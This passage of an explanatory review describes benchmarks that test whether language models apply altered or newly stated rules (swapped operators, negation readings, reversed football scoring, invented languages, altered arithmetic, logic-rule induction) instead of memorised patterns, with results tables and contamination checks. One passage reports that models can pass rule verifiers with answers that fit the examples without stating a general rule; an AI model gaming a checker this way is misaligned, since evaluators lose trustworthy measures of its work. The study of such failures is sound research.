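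The researchers wrote the rules in two notations. The version in small-step operational semantics has 78 rules, each for a very small step. Addition takes three rules, one to work out the left side, one to work out the right side and one to compute the sum. The other version uses the notation of K, a framework for defining programming languages. It has 36 rules, and one of them covers the whole addition.

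A model that can't read these notations would fail whether or not it relies on memorised patterns. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore first gave the models multiple-choice questions on matching rules to English descriptions and descriptions to rules. The wrong options came from closely related rules where possible, so spotting a plus sign was not enough. Most models scored close to 100% in both notations, including on the swapped and unfamiliar versions. Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored about 80–90% when choosing small-step rules to fit a description, mostly because they confused neighbouring rules. These results show that the models could recognise a single rule, but running a program requires choosing and applying many rules in order.

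Two scores summarise the main results. The conditioning score is a model's accuracy with the standard rules minus its accuracy with no rules. The shift score is its accuracy with altered rules minus its accuracy with the standard ones. With the K notation, for example, o3-mini has a conditioning score of 100 − 94 = 6 points. Its shift scores are 41 − 100 = −59 for swapped meanings and 84 − 100 = −16 for unfamiliar symbols.

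The table shows accuracy in percent on 162 short programs, which the researchers adapted by hand from solutions to public coding problems. They replaced the variable names with random strings so that a name like "maxIter" would not reveal a variable's purpose. The first four models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to, and the rest are reasoning models, which are trained to do so.

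| Model | No rules | K, standard | K, swapped | K, unfamiliar | Small-step, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 70 | 2 | 48 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 65 | 81 | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
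| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 98 |

The conditioning scores are hard to interpret. The standard rules describe ordinary C, so a model can ignore them and still answer correctly. GPT-5-mini, which got everything right without rules, had no room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B scored 16 points higher with the K rules but 7 points lower with the small-step rules, although both describe the same language.

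The shift scores are better evidence. Llama 3.3 70B got 56% with unfamiliar symbols, so it could often work from the supplied definitions. It got 3% with swapped meanings, although that version left the keywords unchanged and altered fewer symbols. A habit of using the ordinary meanings can explain this gap, which difficulty in using definitions can't. A tester could confirm this by running each program under the ordinary meanings and counting how many of the model's wrong answers match the results.

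Written reasoning did not help models apply swapped meanings. When the first four models answered immediately, they scored 26–29% with the standard K rules, 8–14% with unfamiliar symbols and 4–6% with swapped meanings. Writing out the steps raised scores by 43 to 52 points with the standard rules and by 30 to 44 points with unfamiliar symbols, but scores with swapped meanings were still only 2–8%. If a model reads plus as addition at every step, working carefully only makes it reach the wrong answer more reliably.

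Accuracy also depends on the notation. With swapped meanings, QwQ scored 71% in K and 7% in the small-step notation, while o3-mini did better in the small-step notation than in K. Testing in only one notation would have given a misleading picture of either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both, which suggests that at least some language models can override a familiar meaning.

Unfamiliar symbols could also lower accuracy by making the prompt longer, because a model may have to process a rare character as several tokens. Thimmaiah and colleagues repeated the unfamiliar-symbol version for GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each take up one token. When the model answered immediately, its accuracy with the K rules fell from 8.2% to 6.2%, so the longer prompt had not caused its low accuracy. The researchers ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini, which is a weak model.

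### Single steps and long programs

In a second PLSemanticsBench task, models must list, in order, the rules needed to run a single statement while the values of the variables stay fixed. Swapping meanings in the K notation also lowered accuracy on this task. The accuracy of o3-mini fell from 93% to 65%, so memorised meanings can interfere even when a model has little to keep track of. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 99% to 98%. In the small-step notation, the swaps changed no model's score by more than 9 points, although many of those scores were already low.

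The hardest task was to write out the whole run of a program, including every rule and intermediate value. Only four of the 11 models ever succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% in the K notation whether the rules were standard, swapped or unfamiliar, so the altered meanings did not cause its low score.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested the three best models on longer programs that people had not written by hand. For one set, a language model translated solutions to competition problems from C++ into C*. For the other, a program called a fuzzer generated code at random, with deeply nested loops and conditions. The median program was 19 lines long in the human-written set, 106 in the translated set and 794 in the random set. Accuracy in the K notation, in percent, was:

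| Model | Programs | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Translated | 83 | 31 | 61 |
| QwQ 32B | Random | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Translated | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | Random | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Translated | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random | 69 | 26 | 49 |

On the random programs, Gemini's penalty for swapped meanings grew from 3 points to 43. A small drop in reliability at each step could produce this increase, without a collapse in the model's ability to follow the new rules. The median random program runs for 190 steps. If a model has to get every step right and its errors are independent, 69% accuracy corresponds to an error rate of about 0.2% per step, and 26% to about 0.7%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a slight tendency to revert to the old meaning can make most answers on long programs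 wrong.

The two controls differ more clearly in the share of individual variables that Gemini predicted correctly. On the random programs, Gemini averaged 94% with the standard rules, 85% with unfamiliar symbols and 53% with swapped meanings. Many of its wrong answers with unfamiliar symbols were therefore nearly right.

### When the usual meaning gives the correct answer

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested two later models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on different meanings of the word "not".

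Suppose that the north gate is open if the south gate is not open, and the south gate is open if the north gate is not open. Is the north gate open? Logicians have developed several ways of reading such rules:

- On the credulous reading, the answer is yes, because the north gate is open in at least one consistent arrangement.
- On the skeptical reading, it is no, because the north gate is not open in all of them.
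- On the well-founded reading, it is undetermined, because nothing outside the loop settles the matter.
- A fourth reading, SLDNF, treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. Here the attempt goes round the loop forever, so this reading gives no definite answer either.

Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules and used logic solvers to compute the answer under each of the four readings. Thirty sets are control items, which contain no loops and have the answer "yes" under every reading. The other 90 contain loops on which the readings disagree. If a model does well on the control items and badly on the rest, it can probably handle rules of that length but not the specified meaning of "not". If it does equally badly on both, its poor performance has some other cause.

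Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly under all four readings. When the prompt specified no reading, the two models gave the same answers as each other on all 120 items, and those answers did not consistently match any of the four readings. If the models had repeated those answers when given a reading, they would have scored 50% on the credulous and skeptical readings and 75% on the other two, so they did not get their perfect scores by using their usual interpretation.

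This is strong evidence that recent models can set aside a default meaning when a prompt asks for another. It does not show that they can learn a new meaning, because all four readings have been in the research literature for decades and probably appeared in the models' training data. The main test also used rule sets of one fixed size, so it can't detect the kind of decline that PLSemanticsBench found in long programs.

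Older and smaller models did worse, for different reasons:

| Model | Accuracy on control items | Accuracy on the three kinds of loop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 78% | 30%, 37% and 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 81% | 38%, 52% and 35% |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 65% | 67%, 62% and 72% |

The first two models had trouble specifically on items where the readings diverge. Qwen2.5-coder made about as many mistakes on the control items as on those, so its failures can't be attributed to the choice of reading. Without the control items, all three models would have appeared unable to follow the specified meaning.

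Bao and colleagues also counted how many of each model's wrong answers matched the answer it gave when no reading was specified. The share was between 47% and 69% for the three models in the table, but each question had only two wrong options, so guessing would also produce many matches. The share was 4% for o4-mini, which scored 81% on the well-founded reading and at least 98% on the others. It usually recognised that the loop was undetermined but then treated "undetermined" as "false" in the next step, which is a mistake in applying the new meaning and has little to do with habit.

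A question that contains a loop may still not distinguish a model that applies the new rule from one that doesn't. If a loop has an odd number of "nots", no consistent arrangement exists. The skeptical answer is then "yes", because a statement counts as holding in every arrangement when there are none. A model that misses the loop and follows the rules like an ordinary chain also answers "yes". Llama3-8B got 25 of the 30 skeptical questions of this kind right, but it never gave the correct reason. On the credulous reading, where the answer is "no", it got only 2 of the same 30 right.

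To separate reading the rules from applying them, the researchers asked the three weaker models only to translate 44 sets of rules into logic programs, and used a solver to work out the well-founded answers. Accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama3-8B. Much of the models' difficulty was therefore in applying the rules.

Fine-tuning raised the score of a different small model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 59% to 93% on rules told as stories like those it was trained on. But when the researchers gave a fine-tuned model the same problems in abstract wording, its score went from 30 to 28 out of 44. The model had become much better at the problems in story form without learning to apply the reading more generally.

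### Football with the scoring reversed

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler task. Two teams take five shots each in a football shoot-out. A model reads the rules and a commentary on every shot, then names the winner, or both teams if they draw. In the ordinary version, each hit scores a point and the higher total wins. One altered version gives points for misses, another awards the match to the team with the lower score, and others replace the points with ice creams or cars. The researchers also had teams shoot a net at a ball, and combined this change with scoring for misses.

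Only some of these changes test whether a model follows the new rule. Counting hits still gives the right winner when teams earn ice creams or cars, or when they shoot a net at a ball. If misses score, counting hits gives the wrong winner unless the teams draw. Each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, so about 25% of matches are draws. A model that always used the ordinary rule would therefore answer about 25% of matches correctly, both in this version and in the one where the lower score wins.

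Albright and colleagues asked 14 models 100 questions on each version. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama called Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes. The 14 models averaged 96% with ordinary scoring, 91% when misses scored and 95% when the lower score won. Gemma 2 27B did worst, falling from 81% with ordinary scoring to 48% when misses scored. GPT-4.1-mini got 78% when the lower score won and 100% in every other version.

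It is unclear whether knowledge of real football caused these errors. Albright and colleagues checked some of the models and found that they were often less certain when they got a question wrong. The researchers point out that this does not establish a bias towards real-world rules, because an uncertain model can also be wrong by chance. It would be more informative to count how often the wrong answer names the team that would win under ordinary scoring.

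Adding three solved examples to the prompt made the results worse. The average fell by 13 points under the new rule that misses score, and by 12 points under ordinary scoring. The examples seem to have disrupted the task as a whole, so the drop is weak evidence of a problem with new rules in particular. The examples also came from the questions that models had found harder.

### Invented languages

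The rules in these tests change only a few things at a time, but Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, asked models to follow descriptions of invented languages with many unusual features. The prompts contained no sample sentences for the models to imitate. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two modes of Qwen, one of which wrote out its reasoning, and collected 50 answers per task from each.

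In one task, Zimmerman and colleagues gave models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English and told them to write a story in a language built from those pairs. A model might produce such pairs just because it had read them in the prompt, so the researchers also gave the models the same list with an instruction to write an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical answer, rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs when it was told to use them and 0.2% when it was told to write ordinary English. OLMo and the reasoning mode of Qwen showed a similar contrast. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two conditions for Llama.

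This control would also work for string rules. If a prompt defines "florp" as X but asks the model to reverse "bcde", the answer should be "edcb". A model that answers "ecdb" may have used the definition just because it was in the prompt.

In another task, models were told to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a text and mark it with the ending "-qw". One version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original. With that instruction, every model produced less similar verb pairs, even though neighbouring words in ordinary text tend to be related. Not all models reliably added the ending, so they followed some parts of the description better than others.

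The translation tasks came closest to testing exact rules, because the researchers could compare each answer with a key. One of them swaps the meanings of tense endings between two invented languages. In the first language, "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the second, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies an ending from one language to the other gets the tense wrong. The full task description has about 15 requirements, covering vocabulary, word order and tense. A harder task has about 17 and uses mostly numbers and punctuation marks, so that the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt.

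On the first translation task, every model's answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were, but a model could achieve this by getting a few words or endings right. Exact matches are stronger evidence, and Qwen's reasoning mode occasionally produced them. On the harder task, its typical answer had a similarity to the key of 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama.

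Zimmerman and colleagues also looked for signs that these languages had appeared in the models' training data. They searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. Only one phrase appeared, between one and four times, in passages unrelated to the task. They then used the same collections to predict the next word of the translation prompts from word sequences alone. Of 12 variants, only one produced a word from the correct answer, and that word was in the wrong place.

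These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, but they are more informative for some models than for others. The collections included the training data of OLMo, which did poorly on the translations. Qwen did best, but its developer has not published its training data. A search for exact phrases can also miss a rule that is worded differently. Even if the languages were new, their features, such as tense endings and changes in word order, are common in real languages, so a model may have followed the descriptions by combining operations it already knew.

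## Testing whether a model infers a new rule from examples

A model that can follow a description of a rule may still fail to work out the rule from examples, such as "bcde" becoming "ecdb". With only examples, the model has to find the rule before applying it, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, suspect that combining these steps is part of the reason language puzzles are hard for models. In these puzzles, a model is given a few translated sentences from an unfamiliar language and has to translate new ones.

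A model can also infer a rule but fail to follow it. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) cites Qiu and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were good at proposing rules but struggled to follow them. Tests should therefore score inferring a rule separately from following it.

### Asking the same questions with and without the rule

A tester can distinguish a model's ability to infer a rule from its ability to apply one by asking the same questions with two different prompts. One prompt contains only examples of the rule, and the other contains the same examples plus a description of the rule. Both prompts should include the examples because they also show the model what an answer looks like. If only one prompt had them, that difference alone could change the scores.

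| Score with the rule stated | Score from examples only | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model can apply the rule and can probably infer it |
| High | Low | The model can apply the rule but did not infer it from these examples |
| Low | Low | The model can't apply the rule reliably, so its ability to infer the rule remains unknown |
| Low | High | The description is unclear or misleading, or the questions don't require the rule |

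### Choosing examples that leave one rule

The comparison is unfair if the examples fit several rules, because they don't show which one the tester intended. To prevent this, the tester lists the rules a model might reasonably infer, applies each one to an example, and crosses out those that give the wrong result. The tester then adds examples until only one rule remains.

Suppose the hidden rule is X and the list contains three alternatives. R reverses the string, T swaps the first and third letters, and Z puts the letters in reverse alphabetical order.

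| Example | X (hidden) | R | T | Z | Struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bcd" | "dcb" | "dcb" | "dcb" | "dcb" | None |
| "bccd" | "dccb" | "dccb" | "ccbd" | "dccb" | T |
| "bcde" | "ecdb" | "edcb" | "dcbe" | "edcb" | R and Z |

The third example alone could have eliminated all three rivals, but the best examples depend on the hidden rule. If the hidden rule were R, "bcde" would leave both R and Z possible, because its letters are already in alphabetical order. The tester would need a string such as "cbed", which R turns into "debc" and Z into "edcb".

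A tester who kept only the third example would also fail to exclude a rule that isn't on the list, "swap the first and fourth letters". This rule agrees with X on every four-letter string but turns "bcdef" into "ecdbf", while X gives "fcdeb". The example "bcd" excludes it, because that string has no fourth letter. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules (Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this fact), so no list of rivals can be complete. A tester can therefore claim only that the examples exclude every rival on a published list.

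*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) automated this process for logic problems. Its problem generator has a list of about 1,500 rival rules, including simple shortcuts and slightly altered copies of the hidden rules. It adds a group of examples only if they eliminate at least one remaining rival. It also rejects a problem if part of the hidden rule fits all the examples by itself.

### When several rules still fit

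Suppose that rules R and Z both fit the examples. For the question "cbed", one rule gives "debc" and the other gives "edcb", so the tester should accept both answers or drop the question. Both rules give "fedc" for the question "cdef", so the tester can score it, but the answer can't show which rule the model found.

If the model writes its rule in a formal language, a program can run it, and the tester can score it in two ways. It is best to report both scores. The first score accepts any rule that fits all the examples. It credits a model for a valid rule the tester didn't think of, but it may also reward an answer that merely lists the examples. The second score runs the rule on further cases and compares the results with those of the hidden rule. It catches such lists, but it can penalise a model for a reasonable rule that fits the examples but differs from the hidden one.

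### MatheMagic: arithmetic with altered rules

O'Brien and colleagues used the paired design in MatheMagic, a test based on simple calculations from a well-known set of school maths problems. They altered the arithmetic in nine ways. Four alterations change how numbers are written, by swapping two digits, reversing the digits, rotating them or putting the result in another base. When digits are reversed, for example, 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, which is reversed to give the answer 223. Three other alterations change the result, by adding a constant, reversing its sign or keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Of the last two, one changes the meaning of the operators, so that plus might mean times, and the other replaces the first number with a value such as the cosine of 60°.

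A random seed selects the calculations and details such as the constant, so testers can generate new tests. O'Brien and colleagues used five test sets of 405 questions each. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | No rule or examples | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 73 | 87 | 84 | 96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 19 | 61 | 65 | 84 | 87 |
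| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 40 | 47 | 71 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 41 | 51 | 82 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | 29 | 39 | 64 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17 | 19 | 17 | 43 | 40 |

The two columns with 512 examples give the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the prompt states the rule. Stating it adds 9 points for GPT-5 and about 30 for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen2.5 1.5B could apply some of the rules but showed no sign of inferring any. Its score from examples was no higher than the roughly 20% that ordinary arithmetic would get. From 64 examples, a version of Qwen2.5 7B adapted to mathematics scored 20%, compared with 35% for the general version.

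GPT-5 did slightly better from 512 examples than from the rule alone, perhaps because the descriptions were short and left some details open. But examples can also mislead. In a sample prompt from the paper, the digits 1 and 7 are swapped, and the two examples are 10 × 3 = 210 and 81 − 1 = 80. The first answer comes from 70 × 3, but the rule also swaps digits in the result, so it should be 270. The second is true in ordinary arithmetic, so it does not reveal the swap. The question that follows, 11 + 77, has the answer 88 with or without the rule. This prompt only illustrates the format, and the scored questions may not share its faults. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several rules may fit even a large set of examples.

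O'Brien and colleagues also classified the mistakes of Qwen2.5 72B. With more examples, the model gave the ordinary arithmetic answer less often and made more failed attempts at a new rule. But when the rule exchanged or reversed digits, the model still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples. When the rule rotated digits, stating it made the model perform worse. Many rotations change nothing, as when 52 rotates by two places, so ordinary arithmetic often happened to give the right answer. They suggest that the description biased the model towards a changed answer even when the rotation changed nothing.

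### Can training teach a model to infer rules?

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on prompts that each contained eight examples, with 2,500 prompts for each alteration. After training on all nine alterations, the model improved by 55 points on new questions with reversed signs. On new questions, its other gains were much smaller than on the training questions, and its accuracy fell by 21 points for exchanged digits and 14 for rotated ones. Training on a single alteration made the model worse at all the others. When the researchers trained it on eight alterations and tested it on the ninth, it clearly improved only when the ninth was the reversed sign, by 31 points.

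O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model memorised superficial patterns instead of learning to infer rules. Their training data may have encouraged this because it came from a single random seed. The seed also sets details such as the constant, so the model may have seen too few versions of each rule to need the examples. Meta-learning is meant to prevent this by changing the rules throughout training.

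When a fine-tuned model improves, the tester needs to know how much of the gain could come from memory or chance. Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026) propose a control for this in the technical manual for a toolkit that fine-tunes small models on altered sums. They fine-tune one copy of a model on a rule such as "add the two numbers, then add 18", and another copy on answers with a random amount between 1 and 18 added to each sum. The second copy has no rule to learn, so its score on held-out sums shows what the first copy could score without learning its rule.

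Marques and colleagues also use a rule that is harder to derive from ordinary addition. It adds 18 to the sum of two numbers if the first is at least as large as the second, and 9 if it is smaller. So 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17, and a model must take the order into account to get both right.

### Recognising a rule instead of inferring it

Examples may only remind a model of a rule it already knows. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 195 real languages. Three models read sentences in an unnamed language, each with a translation, and answered questions about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. Given 16 sentence pairs, the models could name 59% to 80% of the languages. Shuffling the sentences so that they no longer matched their translations hardly affected accuracy. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling changed the two open models' scores by at most 0.6 points.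 The models therefore seem to have relied mainly on what they already knew about each language.

Zhang and colleagues then disguised the languages that use the Latin alphabet by replacing their letters. The models could name almost none of the disguised languages, and shuffling 128 pairs lowered the open models' accuracy by 5 to 6 points. But the models often copied the grammar of the translation. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of languages with other word orders as verb-last, compared with 15% without translations. On the 24 languages that none of the models could identify, neither open model did better than always choosing the most common answer among the world's languages.

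A tester can use the same check for string rules by pairing each string with the answer to a different one. If the score barely falls, the model was not using the examples to find the rule. The model's explanation can't replace this check, because most of the models' answers quoted sentences from the prompt, and they did so just as often when the pairs didn't match.

### Checking the rule itself

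INDUCTION requires the model to write out its rule as a single logical formula. Each problem contains several small worlds of objects, which can have two properties and are connected by two kinds of arrow. Some objects are marked, and the formula must pick out exactly the marked objects in every world. For example, a formula might pick out every object whose arrows of the first kind all lead to objects with a certain property. The worlds are small enough for a program to check the formula on every object.

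A formula can pass this check by treating each world as a special case. GPT-5.2 found a fitting formula for 44% of 375 problems, but its formula was at most 25 symbols longer than the hidden one for only 20% of the problems. Batzoglou then tested the fitting formulas on five new worlds per problem. GPT-5.2's formulas that were at most one symbol longer than the hidden one were right in 89% of the new worlds, while its longer formulas were right in 15%.

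Problem difficulty does not explain why long formulas do worse than compact ones. Batzoglou compared the two kinds on 42 problems for which models had produced both, leaving out formulas identical to the hidden one. The compact formulas were right in 86% of the new worlds and the longer ones in 10%.

Another version of INDUCTION shows that a model can score well without finding the hidden rule when the examples leave many rules open. A formula has to match the marked objects exactly in some worlds and fail to do so in others. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of these problems, but even its compact formulas were right in only 5% of new worlds where they should have matched the marked objects. Many formulas meet this looser requirement without being equivalent to the hidden one.

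Newer models also find formulas that fit the examples more often than they find formulas that hold in new worlds. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 64 deliberately difficult problems. The model found a formula that fit the examples for 58% of the problems on the first attempt and 78% within six attempts, but its final formula was right in every new world for only 30%.

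In a related experiment, a program shortened the models' formulas that fit the original worlds, without changing their results there. On the difficult problems, the average length fell from 128 symbols to 98, but the share of problems with a formula that was right in every new world rose only from 18.9% to 20.0%. Formulas no longer than the hidden one were always right in the new worlds, and those more than 25 symbols longer almost never were. A short formula therefore seems to indicate that the model found the hidden rule, but shortening a formula that fails in new worlds rarely corrects it.

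*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLR-Bench, a test that accepts any rule that fits the examples. The model reads descriptions of trains that travel east or west and has to write a rule in the programming language Prolog, such as one meaning "a train goes east if it has a long car". A program checks whether the rule is valid Prolog, whether it classifies every train correctly and what share of the trains it gets right. At the lowest levels, the eastbound and westbound trains differ only in features that matter to the rule. At the highest level, there are 32 trains with many irrelevant differences, and the rule has five conditions.

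The best model in the 2025 tests, o3, solved 99% of the problems in the easiest of four tiers and 93%, 74% and 45% in the successively harder ones. GPT-4o fell from 93% to 29%, 2% and 0%. All of GPT-4o's rules were valid Prolog, so it failed because it couldn't find rules that fit the examples. Only 80% of o3's answers were valid, so some of its failures may have had other causes. A checker that tests only the given examples can accept answers that state no general rule, so *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) rechecks each rule after renaming the trains and cars. GPT-5 scored 100%, 100%, 77% and 50% on this stricter test. *ReaComp* (2026) reports that symbolic solvers, which search systematically through possible rules, remain accurate at the hardest levels, where language models do badly.

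Fine-tuning worked better here than in MatheMagic. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 10% to 56% in the second tier and from 1% to 20% in the third, although the test rules did not appear in training. The greater variety of rules may have helped. But the training and test rules use the same features, such as colour and length, so the model may have learned to recombine familiar conditions.

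### Writing a program from all the data

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose showing the model every case and asking it to write a program that reproduces them. They say this improves on a held-out test because the program shows which regularities the model has found, and the result no longer depends on whether pre-training included the held-out combinations.

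In their task, a string of four letters determines a grid of 16 cells. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells, so there are 16 possible strings. The model sees all 16 with their grids and writes a Python program. A program that simply lists them would pass a check of its outputs, so Xu and colleagues also measure how far the program compresses the data. They convert it into a table of inputs and outputs and count the entries. A table that treats each letter separately needs eight rows, each with one letter and four cells, which makes 40 entries. Listing all the cases takes 16 rows of four letters and 16 cells, or 320 entries. Each wrong grid adds 20 to the total, L, and the score is:

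C = 100 × (320 − L) ÷ (320 − 40)

Totals below 40 count as 40, and totals above 320 count as 320. A full list therefore scores 0, and the most compact correct table scores 100. A table of 40 entries that gets two grids wrong has an L of 80 and scores about 86.

The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did best when the first letter controlled the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on, with o3-mini scoring 96 and DeepSeek-R1 scoring 90. DeepSeek-R1 fell to 27 when each letter controlled a random row, and no model scored above 10 when each letter controlled four random cells. In that last version, o3-mini's programs were almost always correct but hardly compressed the data.

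A low score may reflect poor programming rather than a failure to infer the rule. Xu and colleagues checked for this by giving four models a full description of the rule and asking them to write the program. Between 98% and 100% of the programs were correct, even with random cells, so the models could program the rule when given it. This works for a simple task, but programming could become the main difficulty for a more complex rule.

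The scoring may also fail when a model writes its program in an unexpected way, because Xu and colleagues use hand-written procedures to convert programs into tables. Having models state their rules in ordinary language would avoid both problems, but people would have to judge the rules. People did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), where models solved puzzles with coloured grids and described the rule behind each one.

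Writing a rule and using one may be different abilities. Xu and colleagues also showed models eight of the 16 cases and asked for the grids of strings the models had not seen. Qwen-Max answered every question correctly when each letter controlled a row, but its programs scored only 47. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. A poor program is therefore weak evidence that a model can't generalise, and a model that writes a good program may not use that rule when it answers directly.

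## Testing whether answers come from memorised patterns

Testers choose new combinations and new rules so that memory should be of little use. This can fail, so it helps to test directly whether answers come from memory. Suppose a tester tells a model to swap the first and last letters of "bcde", and it correctly answers "ecdb". The model could have used memory to produce that answer in several ways, and each needs its own test.

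| What the model may be using | How it could reach "ecdb" | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered item | Its training data contained this question and its answer | Search the training data, or ask a question that did not exist during training |
| A remembered template | It has a routine for questions that begin "Swap the first and last" and ignores the rest | Keep the wording and change the rule, or keep the rule and change the wording |
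| Similar examples | Its training data contained similar strings, and it estimates the answer from theirs | Check whether a simple program that predicts from similar examples also succeeds |

### Checking for remembered questions

If the training data are public, the tester can search them for the test items. Developers run similar searches to keep test items out of training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods. One removes training text that shares too many word sequences with a benchmark, a public test set for comparing models. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It can catch reworded questions that the first method misses, but someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

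When the training data are secret, outsiders can only search the web, which is a weak substitute for searching the data. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, looked for their handwritten problems in the top 100 Google results, in textbooks and on sites such as GitHub. A problem missing from all of these could still be in data that a developer bought or generated, and a problem the search did find would not necessarily be in the training data.

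The tester can also give the model the opening words of a question and ask for the rest, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. A long word-for-word continuation is strong evidence of memorisation. Failure to continue does little to rule this out, because the model may have memorised the answer without the exact wording. If the tester can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they can also check whether these probabilities are unusually high for the public test questions.

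### Asking questions that did not exist during training

Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k to find out how much models relied on remembered questions. It is a new counterpart to GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K problems of the required difficulty. Someone else then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

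The researchers also matched the two sets for the number of steps and the size of the answers, which left 1,205 new problems. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was no harder for them.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on those in GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as we would expect if they had memorised part of it. But even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of its problems.

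The leading models of mid-2024 did about equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a capable model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. They think it less likely that developers had kept GSM8K out of these models' training more carefully, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

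New test questions can end up in the training data of later models. The researchers kept GSM1k private, but to test closed models they had to send the questions to the companies that run them. Tests of string rules can avoid this problem because a program can generate new questions each time the test is run. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of 12 letters, so a random one is almost certainly absent from any training data.

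Another approach is to compare older tests with newer ones. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from three tests outside mathematics. Models did about 5% worse on the rewritten questions for the test from 2022. The difference was negligible for the 2024 test, and there was none for the November 2025 test. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the three tests involve different tasks, so their age may not be the reason.

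A question that a model has never seen may still closely resemble ones that it has. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a benchmark's training questions and another copy on its test questions. Both copies then took the test, and the copy trained on the test questions did almost no better. On medical exam questions, it scored 75.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other copy and 52.2% for the original model. On competition mathematics, both copies scored 74.0%.

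Training on the test questions did give an advantage when fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. The copy trained on them scored 64% in mathematics, and the other copy scored 42%. Chen and colleagues infer that the training and test questions in these benchmarks are too alike for the test to measure generalisation after reinforcement learning. A model could do well on the test either by learning a general method or by learning templates common to both sets.

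### Keeping the wording and changing the rule

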